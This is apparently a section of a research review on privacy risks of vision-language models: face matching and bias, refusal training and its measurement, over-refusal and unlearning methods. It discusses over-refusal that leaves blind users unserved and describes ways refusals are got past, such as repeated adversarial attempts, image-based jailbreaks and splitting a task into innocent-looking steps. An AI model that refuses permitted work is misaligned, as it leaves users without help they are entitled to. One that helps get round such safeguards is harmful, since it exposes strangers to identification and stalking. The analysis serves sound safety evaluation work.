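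The service's gallery of faces from across the internet was the hardest component to replace. The students seem to have reached a similar view. They withheld their code and, according to Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, instead published advice on how to be removed from the databases I-XRAY relied on. Publicity also carried a risk, and The Harvard Crimson (2024) describes the students' worry about informing the wrong people along with the right ones.

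The demonstration shows that the combination can work but doesn't reliably measure how often. A promotional video naturally shows successes, and the students published no error rate for a representative group of strangers.

### Whose faces the systems confuse

Face matching systems make more errors for some groups of people than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes the causes of missed matches from those of false matches. Systems often miss genuine matches because of poor photography, such as an underexposed picture of a dark-skinned person or a camera set at the wrong height for someone very tall. False matches between similar-looking people occur even in excellent pictures, and may result from training data that included too few people from a group. NIST's large 2019 study found that false match rates varied much more between groups than miss rates did.

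Some algorithms still have much higher false match rates for some groups than for others. Grother's 2026 talk gives results for one such algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35 at a fixed threshold. The algorithm falsely matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. At those rates, searching a gallery of 100,000 men from the same country as the man in the photo would produce about four false candidates for a Polish man and 63 for a Vietnamese man.

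A buyer can reduce differences in error rates between demographic groups through the choice of algorithm. NIST (2019) reported that the search algorithms with the most equal error rates were also among the most accurate. Its advice applies to specific products, so claims that face recognition as a whole is biased or now fair are too general to guide a purchase.

The pattern for general models is less clear. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used a benchmark on which Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 76.7% of pairs of white faces and 60.4% of pairs of African faces, while the dedicated matcher scored between 97.7% and 99.3% for every group. But on a different benchmark, Öztürk and colleagues found that five of eight models had their highest error rate on white people. In Elobaid's results, Gemini's scores ranged from 80.1% for Asian women to 94.5% for Black women and white men. Each of those groups had only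 120 samples, so a score of 80% could be off by about seven points.

Öztürk and colleagues point out that a model can look fair, with only a small gap between groups, because it is wrong about everyone. Testers should report each group's error rates at the threshold the product will use, along with the gaps between groups.

### Harms and benefits so far

Some of the most serious documented harms from face matching come from police searches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a face search linked a blurry still from a shop's camera to his driving-licence photo. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would not arrest people based on a face recognition result alone.

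An investigative search always returns lookalikes, so a case like this can happen even when the software works as designed. The officer who reviews the list may trust the top result because the system is usually right. General models could make this worse if police use them to explain matches. Estrada-Real and colleagues propose this as an aid to human reviewers, but warn that a convincing explanation may have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. A fluent description of matching cheekbones could persuade an officer who would have doubted a score alone.

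Governments have used face recognition against protesters. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom the authorities tracked down with face recognition after he staged a peaceful one-man protest on the Moscow metro. Accurate matching made this harm possible, and a more accurate system would have been more likely to find him.

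Face search has also helped people harass women. In 2016 users of a Russian search app matched pictures of women who had appeared in pornography with the women's social media profiles, then contacted their friends and families. As with geolocation, the number of stalkers who use face search is hard to estimate.

All these cases involved dedicated face-matching systems. They are good evidence of what happens when people can identify strangers, but they don't show that a general model adds much to the danger. A developer could measure how much it adds with the same kind of comparison as for geolocation, using photos of consenting strangers and counting wrong identifications as well as correct ones.

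The same searches can find missing people. In 2018 Delhi police reported that a four-day trial had identified nearly 3,000 missing children among those living in children's homes, though the figure doesn't show how many returned to their families. A false match does less harm here than in a criminal case if staff check it before contacting anyone, so a more lenient threshold makes sense.

Blind people would benefit from knowing who has just walked into the room, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped to make this possible someday. A blind user's phone could do this with the faces of 200 friends and colleagues who have agreed to it, rather than a gallery of the whole internet. At a false match rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, it would wrongly give one of their names to about one stranger in 50, and it could not identify the other 49.

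## Training a model to refuse

If a model can match or name faces, its developer can train it to refuse some requests to do so. This training doesn't remove the skill, so the developer can still allow harmless uses and can tighten or loosen the policy later, but anyone who gets past the refusal can use the skill at full strength.

### From a policy to a trained refusal

The developer first writes a policy that specifies which requests the model should decline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models in the company's products should behave, is a published example. Perceptual skills need quite specific rules. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4V refuse three kinds of request about people in images:

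- identifying someone, which included judging whether two photos show the same person
- stating sensitive traits such as age or race
- drawing conclusions that nothing in the image or text supports, such as what job a woman does

A rule that covered only naming people would miss requests to compare two photos, which none of the four models in Elobaid's tests refused.

The developer then collects training examples, each pairing an image and a request with the response the model should give. For harmful examples, that response is a refusal. The set also needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones but have full answers, or the model may learn to refuse any request about an image with a face in it.

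OpenAI built GPT-4V's refusal training examples in two ways. For illicit advice, it replaced some phrases in harmful requests with pictures. GPT-4 chose the phrases, and human reviewers removed the poor results. OpenAI also varied the system messages, the background instructions a model receives before the user's request, so that the model would still refuse under different instructions. For unsupported conclusions, it used requests that testers had tried while looking for weaknesses. One example paired a photo of a person with a question about their personality type, and the target response was a one-line apology. OpenAI does not describe how it built the examples for identifying people.

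Training then makes the wanted responses more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-4V on human feedback, using people's preferences between responses to steer the model. For its later reasoning models, OpenAI also used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through the written policy before it answers.

Finally, the developer measures how often the model refuses three separate sets of requests: plain ones that break the policy, adversarial ones that try to get around the training, and legitimate ones. Refusal rates should be high on the first two sets and low on the third. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4V's refusals were short. Extra training raised the share of short refusals from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice, and from 7.5% to 50% for unsupported conclusions. A long refusal can affect privacy, since a model may describe a person in detail before declining to name them.

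### Refusing to name people

Before GPT-4V's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and that its accuracy on them had fallen to 0%. The second figure is more reassuring because it means the few responses that weren't refusals didn't give the right name, though they may have given a wrong one.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) separates plain requests from adversarial ones. A score of 1.00 means the model refused every request, or so nearly every request that the score rounds to 1.00.

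| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

All three models handled plain requests well. On adversarial requests, o1 failed 23% of the time, while o3, released only months later, failed 5% of the time.

OpenAI does not give the number of requests in each set, so it is hard to know how much a perfect score means. If a model refuses all of n requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that failure rate has a 5% chance of refusing them all. This limit is 3% for 100 requests and about 10% for 30 requests, the size of one of the text categories in the same system card.

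Later image tests leave out person identification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published three months after the o3 results, introduced tests in six categories: hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. The same tests appear in the image sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They don't show whether GPT-6 Astra refuses to name strangers more reliably than o3 did.

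OpenAI has said it plans to retire other tests on which its models scored close to perfect. Similar scores might explain why it dropped the plain requests, but not the adversarial ones, on which even o3 failed one time in 20.

ChatGPT agent correctly refused 98.5% of tasks in a test of privacy-invading requests, the closest substitute for a test of face identification. The policy behind the test bars the agent from searching online for personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. On a harder set of conversations modelled on real use, 93.2% of its responses about personal data complied with OpenAI's policy. Neither score measures face identification separately, and an agent could refuse to look up a home address but still name the person in a photo.

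All these figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. GPT-5 refused far less often in independent tests by Sun and colleagues. The naming questions in those tests included invented names and documents, so they differ from asking who a stranger is, but the gap in refusal rates suggests that refusals depend heavily on the form of the request.

### Why 95% can mean almost anything

The formula for repeated attempts at a CAPTCHA also applies to refusals. With a refusal rate of r and independent tries, the chance of at least one answer in k tries is

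1 − rᵏ

If a model refuses 95% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

| Refusal rate per try | At least one answer in 5 tries | At least one answer in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 73% | over 99% |
| 88% | 47% | 92% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% |

Real tries are not independent. Suppose that a model always refuses 95 of the 100 prompts in a test and always answers the other five. Its refusal rate is 95%, but the chance of getting an answer depends on what the user does:

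- A person who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 20 times has a 5% chance, because repetition changes nothing.
- A person who tries 20 different prompts has a 68% chance.
- A person who has learned from someone else which prompts work will succeed on the first try.

The same refusal rate can therefore mean a success rate from 5% to 100%. Repeating the same request usually works less well than the formula predicts. People who change their approach after each refusal, or share what worked, can do much better.

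An answer is also useless to a stalker if the name is wrong. The chance that one try yields the right name is

(1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when the model answers

If a model refuses 95% of requests and names the right person in 60% of the cases it answers, a stalker has a 3% chance of getting the right name on each try, and a 46% chance of getting it at least once in 20 independent tries. The stalker might also get wrong names and have to work out which one was right.

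For GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses a measure that better fits persistent attackers. The attackers adjust their strategy after each response, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. In a separate test with fixed prompts, an attacker model not used in training wrote half the prompts, so that OpenAI could check that the model hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. Older models scored lower on the fixed prompts, as OpenAI expected, because the attackers had written them to target earlier models. Something similar may have lowered o1's score on adversarial identification requests.

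The fixed prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, but a developer could test person identification in the same way. The developer would then report the share of photos for which at least one of 20 varied attempts produced the right name.

### Location questions and context

A policy can forbid a model from naming anyone from a photo, but a similar ban on naming places would be hard to defend because most people see no harm in identifying the Eiffel Tower. The model has to decide how much location detail is appropriate for each photo. Yang and colleagues tested this with VLM-GeoPrivacy, their benchmark of 1,200 photos.

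The researchers began with more than 100,000 photos from public collections. A small model selected those that showed people, sensitive events, identifying details or private spaces, and the researchers kept the harder cases, such as photos with a small street sign in the background. The main concern is a bystander in the background in 31% of the final set and someone who happens to be in the foreground in 30%. Posed portraits make up 15% and sensitive events 11%.

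Annotators answered seven questions about each photo. Six were about its context, including how recognisable the place is, whether the photographer meant to show it, and whether a face is visible. The seventh was how much location detail a model should give. Their guidelines drew on European data protection law, a UN human rights treaty and US law on children's privacy, and set "no location" as the default for home interiors and residential areas, religious and political gatherings, unlawful behaviour, and children.

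The labels therefore record careful judgements under one set of rules, not the wishes of the people in the photos. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that norms may differ between cultures. Even trained annotators disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve their differences on 39 of the 200 photos that two people had labelled.

The researchers tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions and a plain open question, and they report detailed leak rates for nine of them under three ways of asking:

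- **Plain:** a single question about where the photo was taken, which also asked the model to choose an appropriate level of detail.
- **Step by step:** follow-up questions that narrowed the location from country to exact place and asked for a best guess.
- **Adversarial:** a known jailbreak method that puts part of the instruction in a second image.

The table's middle three columns show how often each model gave at least a country when the annotators wanted no location. The last column shows how often the model gave less detail than they wanted, across all photos, when asked plainly.

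| Model | Plain | Step by step | Adversarial | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 7.1% |
| o3 | 72.0% | 99.2% | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 85.0% | 100% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.5% | 88.3% | 99.4% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4% | 37.7% | 15.6% | 39.2% |

When asked plain questions, GPT-5 gave a location for five in six of the photos where the annotators wanted none. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for only one in five, but it often gave too little detail, even on some photos where the exact place would have been fine. No model did well at both withholding locations and giving enough detail.

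Under adversarial prompts, GPT-5 nearly always gave an exact location. The size of its errors implies that the annotators wanted no location for about 41% of photos, a country or city for 20%, and the exact place for 39%. A model that refused every question would therefore have been right on about 41% of photos, and one that always gave the exact place would have been right on 39%. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 49.3% and GPT-5 on 45.3%, so using the context made neither much more accurate than a model that gave the same kind of answer every time.

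Small differences between models mean little, because the same model's results vary between runs. In the main test, o3 gave too much detail on 38.9% of photos, but it averaged 46.1% over three more runs of the plain question.

Under adversarial prompts, o3 gave a location for only 19.3% of the photos where it should have given none, but polite follow-up questions raised that figure to 99.2%. Its training may have taught it to recognise signs of an attack, which are absent from an ordinary conversation. Its resistance was also indiscriminate, as it gave too little detail on 45.6% of all photos under adversarial prompts.

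The models gave less location detail when a face was visible, but they adjusted much less than the annotators did. On photos with a visible face, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 gave too much detail more often than too little. On photos without one, the models that Yang and colleagues compared gave too little more often than too much. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1-mini often did better than GPT-4.1, probably because its lower confidence in the location led it to decline more often.

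Part of the problem is that models don't apply rules in open answers that they can use in multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 picked the annotators' level of detail for 64.7% of photos when it had a summary of the guidelines and answered all seven multiple-choice questions. Without the guidelines and the six context questions, it did so for 49.0%. But its answers to the plain open question matched its own multiple-choice answers only 38% of the time. A model may therefore do much better on a developer's test of whether it knows the policy than it does with users.

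Adding worked examples to the prompt made all five models tested more accurate and less likely to give too much detail. For each test photo, the researchers gave the model similar photos from the rest of the collection, along with the annotators' answers. With three examples, GPT-5's rate of giving too much detail fell by 24.9%. Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether this is a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points, so the remaining rate could be roughly 36% or 23%, respectively. Either would be a considerable gain without retraining, though the method needs a large stock of labelled photos and makes every request longer.

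### When the request looks innocent

The main objection to refusal training for visual skills has three premises:

1. A model can refuse a harmful request only if something in the request marks it as harmful.
2. Harmful requests for visual skills often carry no such mark.
3. When a harmful task would give itself away, the user can often split it into steps that each look innocent.

If all three are true, a model that answers ordinary questions will also help many people who mean harm, however well its developer trains it.

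The first premise has an important exception. A developer can have the model refuse a whole class of requests, whatever the user's intentions, as OpenAI did with requests to identify people. This works if the class is easy to recognise and society can do without its harmless uses. Requests to name a person in a photo are easy to recognise, but people disagree about whether society can do without the harmless ones. Refusing all requests to read text or extract the fields of an invoice would defeat the purpose of the product.

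The second premise is hard to deny, as the photo of the terraced house showed. Neutral questions are also common. In a sample of early users' prompts to GPT-4V, OpenAI found that 20% asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" A stalker's neutral question would be hard to distinguish from these.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued for the third premise in 2024, and cases involving visual skills and documents support it. In I-XRAY, the language model never processed a face, and in the extortion case Anthropic reported, organising the financial records looked innocent on its own. A user can also split the steps between different models, so no single developer sees the whole task.

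The step-by-step results from VLM-GeoPrivacy are weaker evidence for this premise, because the last question openly asks for a precise location. They show that a model can become less cautious during a conversation even when the user is open about what they want.

Annotators agreed on many of the VLM-GeoPrivacy photos, which suggests that context often reveals more than the wording of a request. A longer conversation can also reveal a purpose that no single message does. OpenAI tests for this with conversations about self-harm and violence, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on all of them.

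OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The flag partly helps when harmful and harmless users send identical requests, because it gives the model some information beyond the photo and the question. OpenAI would be able to flag a stalker with a record of threatening prompts, but the model would have no way to tell a stalker with a new account from the owner of the house.

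A model can also give a less detailed answer instead of refusing. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea with GPT-5. It argued that all-or-nothing refusal works badly for dual-use requests, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one isn't. In its "safe-completions" training, OpenAI therefore assesses the content of the response rather than the user's intent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was much more helpful than o3 and safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and that its remaining failures were less severe.

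In an exercise that supports part of that claim, 25 specialists from defence, intelligence and law enforcement used the two models to plan violent attacks without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5's response as safer 65% of the time. OpenAI attributes the result both to the new training and to differences in how much detail the models gave. OpenAI's dual-use examples are biology and cybersecurity, so the evidence for photographs is indirect.

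For the house photo, naming only the city would protect the resident from a stalker who already knows her city, but would still help one who doesn't. The limited answer could also mislead the owner who is checking whether her picture is safe to post, because she may conclude that the model can't find her street. The model should tell her that it has limited its answer, and perhaps point out the visible clues without naming the address. A stalker could use these clues too, but would have to do the rest of the search without the model.

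The third reply is that refusals stop people who give up easily. Suppose 1,000 people want a chatbot to name a stranger. Of these, 900 ask once, plainly, and the model answers 1% of them. The other 100 each make 20 independent adversarial attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. About nine people in the first group and 64 in the second get an answer, so the refusals stop the other 927.

Refusals in this example prevent most of the attempts, but they are least effective against the most determined people, who may also be the most dangerous. Some of the 927 will use a face search service or an open-weight model instead. Refusals help most against spur-of-the-moment misuse, when someone wouldn't bother to look for another tool.

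### The cost to legitimate users

Over-refusal is easy to overlook, because a developer can raise every safety score by making the model decline more often. In OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, o1 wrongly refused 14% of harmless text requests that touch on sensitive subjects, such as a request to translate a dangerous-sounding sentence. o3 wrongly refused 16% and o4-mini 19%. OpenAI also describes testing over-refusal on requests that combine text and images, but it published only safety scores for those requests.

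The same system card shows that a small gain in safety can come with a large loss in helpfulness. OpenAI compared refusals by GPT-4o and o3 when each could call the same image generator. The share of safe outcomes rose from 96% with GPT-4o to 98% with o3, but the share of harmless requests fulfilled fell from 86% to 55%. The trade-off may not be the same for interpreting images, which is a different task from generating them, but a developer who published only the safety figures would appear to have made a clear improvement.

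A model can also wrongly refuse to answer when it has all the information it needs. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent for bias with questions whose answers were in the supplied text, most of its errors were mistaken refusals.

Refusing to answer questions about people most clearly disadvantaged the blind and low-vision testers at Be My Eyes, whose pilot of GPT-4V began in March 2023 with nearly 200 people. They asked about the people around them, faces in social media posts and their own faces. One tester called it "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

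The distinction between describing a person and identifying them matters because a model trained to be cautious about faces may refuse to do either. For example, a user might ask for a description of their grandmother's smile in an old photograph. The user already knows who she is, so the description wouldn't reveal a stranger's identity, but the model may still refuse. At 25,000 description requests a day, wrongly refusing 1% would leave 250 unanswered.

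Descriptions also carry risks. GPT-4V could be confidently wrong, and one tester reported that it had described a menu item that wasn't there. A blind user can't easily check a claim about someone's face, and a biased description could affect how the user treats that person. Be My Eyes let users switch from the AI to a human volunteer, which helped with some of the model's failures, but some users might prefer not to show the picture to another person.

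OpenAI worked on describing people without naming them, and also asked whether blind people should receive special consideration. An exception would be easier to justify in a product for blind users than in a general chatbot, where anybody can claim to be blind. To measure how refusal training affects blind users, a developer should include their requests in the legitimate test set and count how often the model describes a person properly without naming them. The set should also include photos in which a caption or badge gives the person's name.

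People also disagree about whether a model should identify public figures in images. OpenAI raised this as an open question in 2023, using the computing pioneer Alan Turing as its example. A student who finds an unlabelled portrait of Turing has a good reason to ask who he is, and the answer threatens nobody's privacy. Blind news readers could learn which politician appears in a photo, as sighted readers usually can by looking.

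The main argument against an exception for famous people is that it is hard to decide who qualifies. Fame varies by country and fades with time. A local councillor, a minor online performer and a woman who was in the news once ten years ago are all somewhat public, and naming any of them could expose them to harassment. Even with heads of state, a model might mistake a lookalike for the real person. An exception also creates a technical problem, because the model must recognise someone before it can decide whether they are famous enough to name. A developer therefore can't allow the exception while training the model to ignore faces.

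Refusing to name anyone from memory protects fewer private people than it seems to, because most have too few labelled pictures online for a model to recall their names. Most of the names that refusals withhold belong to famous people. The people who benefit most are those in between, who have enough pictures online for a model to recognise them but little of the protection available to famous people. A test that divides its photos into celebrities and private individuals would miss this group. Refusal protects more private people if the model can also search the web for matching faces, since it may then be able to name people who were not in its training data.

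## Removing the skill from the model

If a skill is successfully removed from a model, someone who gets past the model's refusals still can't use it. Developers can blur or filter training images, alter the trained model to remove chosen knowledge (unlearning), or suppress certain internal features while the model runs.

### Blurring faces before training

To keep faces out of the training data, a developer runs a face detector over every image and blurs or covers each face it finds. The model then learns from a wedding photo and its caption, but has no clear face to connect with the name in the caption.

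Early evidence of how hiding faces in training images affects accuracy comes from *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021). ImageNet is a collection of 1.4 million images used to train object recognition programs. Yang, Yau and colleagues marked its faces with a commercial detector and paid people to correct the detector's mistakes. They found 562,626 faces in 17% of the images, although only three of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people. They then trained 15 networks on clear, blurred and covered versions of the images, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a network's five best guesses. On average, blurring lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and covering lowered it by 0.7. The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces, such as harmonicas (8.9 points with blurring) and masks (8.7 points).

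*DataComp* (2023), a competition to build better image-text datasets, blurred faces by default and also reported little effect on performance, though its tasks mainly involved recognising things. Blurring can do more harm when a model has to generate pictures. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) reports that an image generator trained on blurred faces matched the requested layout less well, by 0.4 to 5 points depending on the dataset.

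A recent experiment comes closer to today's vision-language models. In *Privacy Blur* (2025), Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta trained MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, from scratch on 2.1 billion images and their captions. It classified 64.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly after training on clear faces and 64.4% after training on blurred ones. Across four classification tests, blurring lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points. On traffic signs, accuracy was 3.5 points higher after training on blurred faces and 2.6 points lower after training on blacked-out faces. Traffic signs don't have faces, so differences of this size are probably chance variation between training runs.

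Blurring faces therefore does little harm to performance, at least for models that recognise things. Mahloujifar and colleagues didn't test whom the finished model could still name, so their work doesn't show whether blurring prevents identification. A model might still connect a name with a footballer's shirt number or a politician's usual podium. Some faces also go unblurred. In 20 categories that Yang, Yau and colleagues chose as difficult, both the detector and the human checkers missed about one face per 50 images. A famous person may appear in thousands of training images, so some clear pictures of them could remain. A developer could measure the effect of blurring on identification by training two small models, one with clear faces and one with blurred, and giving both the naming and matching tests described earlier.

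*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) gives another reason for doubt. Networks trained on blurred faces still developed units that responded to clear faces, though fewer than usual, and several of these units seemed to respond specifically to women's faces.

The type of blur matters if the developer also publishes the images. Ordinary blurring spreads the information in a face or number plate across nearby pixels without destroying it. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to reverse the blur on number plates rather than faces, because reconstructing real people's faces would have been unethical. Reversing the blur raised a plate reader's accuracy per character from 35% to 88% on lightly blurred plates and from 26% to 60% on more heavily blurred ones. When they replaced each plate with a mosaic of 16 coloured blocks, accuracy stayed at about 25%, close to the 22% scored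 on plates replaced with a single colour.

A developer could clean documents in a similar way, with a redaction model like the one Chen and colleagues trained. That would keep the new model from memorizing details about the people in those documents. It wouldn't stop the model from reading a payslip a user uploads later, since the model can learn to read letters and numbers from other text. Blurring number plates has the same limitation.

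### Forgetting invented people

Unlearning starts from a finished model. It is hard to test on real private individuals because nobody knows exactly what the model learned about them. Researchers therefore invent people, teach the model about them, and then try to make it forget some of them.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built FIUBench, one such test, from 400 computer-generated faces. They gave each face an invented name, address, health record and criminal history, and wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about it. They trained a model on all 400, then tried to make it forget 5% of them while remembering the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on only the other 95%. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two copies would behave alike.

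Let L be the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answers. Ordinary training lowers L. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, raises it for the people to forget. A variant called gradient difference also protects what the model should keep, by minimising

L(people to keep) − L(people to forget)

A third method raises L for the people to be forgotten while keeping the model's predictions about everyone else close to what they were. The fourth, refusal training, teaches the model to decline questions about those people to be forgotten.

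The table gives results for Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight model from Meta with 11 billion parameters. Usefulness combines the quality of its answers about the people whose information it should keep with its accuracy on general visual tasks. The third column shows how many of the private keywords appeared in its answers. The last column tests whether the model still assigns high probability to private answers even if it doesn't give them, and a high score means traces remain.

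| Method | Usefulness | Private keywords given | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the forgotten people | 85.3 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| Gradient difference | 48.4 | 21.9 | 18.2 |
| Predictions held close | 52.4 | 4.5 | 13.7 |
| Refusal training | 65.7 | 0.3 | 42.3 |

The copy that never learned about the people to be forgotten still produced 14.8% of the keywords, probably because some are easy to guess. A much lower score therefore indicates damage or refusal rather than better forgetting. Gradient ascent scored 1.6% because it damaged the model so badly that its score on general visual tasks fell to zero. Refusal training kept the model more useful than the other methods did, and the model revealed almost nothing, but this method left by far the strongest traces.

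MLLMU-Bench, by Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), checks more closely what else disappears. It has 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities, and scores the model on four sets of questions:

- the people it should forget
- the same people in new poses, with reworded questions
- the invented people it should remember
- the celebrities, whom it knew before the experiment

In one test, the researchers used gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, forget 5% of the invented people. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell by 7.3 points, from 51.7% to 44.4%. But the model also became worse at answering questions about people in general. Its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember fell by 7.0 points, and the share of blanks about celebrities that it filled in correctly halved, from 17.4% to 8.7%.

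Newer methods haven't eliminated the trade-off. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench under the same conditions. Gradient difference tied with a newer method, MIP-Editor, for the best overall score. Gradient difference made the model forget more, while MIP-Editor preserved more of its usefulness.

Developers would also have to repeat the process as new deletion requests arrived. *MLUBench* (2026) applied successive batches of requests to Qwen3-VL-4B. With gradient ascent, usefulness on the first task was 0.277 after one batch, 0.125 after two and 0.007 after three. The benchmark's own method, LUMoE, kept it at 0.91 throughout. This suggests the collapse is avoidable, though independent tests would be more convincing.

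*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that related facts could still lead a model to a person after its direct answers about them had weakened. It also found no consistent advantage in changing only the vision part of the model, only the language part, or both, so the link between a face and a name doesn't seem to be stored in one place that a developer could remove.

### Erasing private text

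The benchmarks above test what a model remembers. But when a user uploads an identity card, the private details are in the picture and the model only has to read them. To prevent this, a developer has to remove part of the model's ability to read.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Suppression*, tried to remove the skill without harming other reading. They made 5,000 cards that combined a face with invented names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, and a copy of each card without those details. They first trained models to respond to the full card as if the details weren't there. This seemed to work perfectly, but when the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer, the models completed it with the private details about as often as before the training.

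To find out why, they swapped the model's internal features between the full card and the blank copy at different layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which has 36 layers, training had mostly changed the features from about layer 30 onwards. By that layer, the model had already picked up around 60% of the private details.

Their own method, VIPE, acts on earlier layers. Let f₁ be the internal features for the full card and f₂ those for the blank copy, so that d = f₁ − f₂ represents the private text. Making d zero would also damage ordinary reading, because private and harmless text share many features. VIPE therefore shrinks only

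‖(I − P)d‖

where P picks out the part of d that lies along directions the model also uses for harmless text, plus a few random directions that loosen the constraint. The training also rewards the model for giving the same response to both cards.

The next table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. OCRBench v2 is a test of general text reading.

| Method | Details leaked | Details leaked once an answer was begun | OCRBench v2 |
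|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.4% | 79.4% | 32.9% |
| Training on safe responses only | 0% | 79.1% | 33.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| MMUnlearner | 0% | 0% | 10.4% |
| VIPE | 0% | 0.04% | 30.1% |

Gradient ascent and MMUnlearner, an unlearning method that changes only selected parameters, stopped the leaks but destroyed most of the model's ability to read. They also left models unable to answer harmless questions, such as simple arithmetic, when a private card was in view. VIPE lowered LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's score by less than three points and did not lower that of a second model, Qwen2.5-VL. On a separate set of private images, VIPE cut LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's leak rate from 67.3% to 1.5%, or to 6.5% when an answer had already been started.

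This is the best evidence that a developer can separate one kind of text from the rest. However, the model learned to ignore contact details, and most contact details in ordinary documents are there for a good reason. An accountant needs the supplier's address from an invoice, and a blind person needs the phone number on a letter from the hospital. The model could fail at both tasks with almost no change in its general reading score, so a developer should test such documents separately.

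### Suppressing a concept while the model runs

Some methods intervene each time the model answers instead of changing its parameters, for instance by masking certain visual features or shifting the model's internal state away from a concept. These methods are quick to apply, and the operator can turn them off for a trusted customer, but anyone running a downloaded model can also turn them off.

Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Cerberus*, started from this kind of steering:

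1. They gave the model sentences with and without private information, and told it which kind each was.
2. They recorded the model's internal state at each layer and subtracted the states for one kind from those for the other.
3. They found the direction v along which these differences varied most. At some layers, this direction distinguished private from ordinary text more than 95% of the time.
4. They changed the parameters W of selected layers to W + c × v, where c sets the strength.

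The last step makes the suppression permanent, so it doesn't slow the model down. The method relies on the model recognising private content and then refusing to discuss it.

Across three models and two sets of images with invented personal details, the average refusal rate rose from about 1% to 93.3%. The models refused at most 1.3% of unrelated visual questions. On real scanned documents, they refused between 90.5% and 96.5% of requests when the page contained personal information, and between 0.5% and 6.5% when it didn't. The strength of the intervention had to be set carefully, because slightly too much disrupted ordinary tasks and slightly too little let private details through.

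The researchers got the 93.3% by searching the responses for typical refusal phrases, and they counted nonsense as a refusal. They didn't check how often a private detail appeared or whether the model could still read it, so the figure doesn't measure a drop in leakage. The paper also gives two refusal rates for one model on requests for email addresses, 79% in its table and 35% in its text.

The model loses more usefulness than the figures for unrelated questions show. One of the paper's examples of a private document is an old travel expense report, the sort of page an office would want a model to process. The evaluation counts a refusal to extract personal details from it as a success.

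### Which skills can a developer separate?

Removing a skill works only if the model stays useful without it. The evidence that this is possible varies widely between skills, and for some there are arguments but no empirical evidence.

| Skill | Can a developer remove it alone? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Naming particular people | Partly, with some damage elsewhere | Experiments on invented people and a few celebrities |
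| Naming anyone from memory | Probably, by blurring faces before training | Judgement, since the experiments measured only the cost |
| Deciding whether two faces match | Doubtful | Judgement |
| Reading contact details | Yes, in tests on invented details | Experiments |
| Reading text and parsing documents | Hardly at all | Mostly judgement |
| Geolocation | Hardly at all | Judgement |

Names of private people look the easiest to separate from a model's other abilities, because a model can describe a face without knowing whose it is, and few harmless tasks depend on remembering those names. Ma and colleagues define unlearning as removing only the private facts attached to a face while keeping the model's ability to describe what it sees.

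Face matching is harder to remove without losing other skills. A model that can describe a face in enough detail to help a blind user has much of what it needs to compare two faces. Blurring faces in training images might weaken both abilities, and the losses on masks and harmonicas suggest that the model would also get worse at recognizing objects close to a face.

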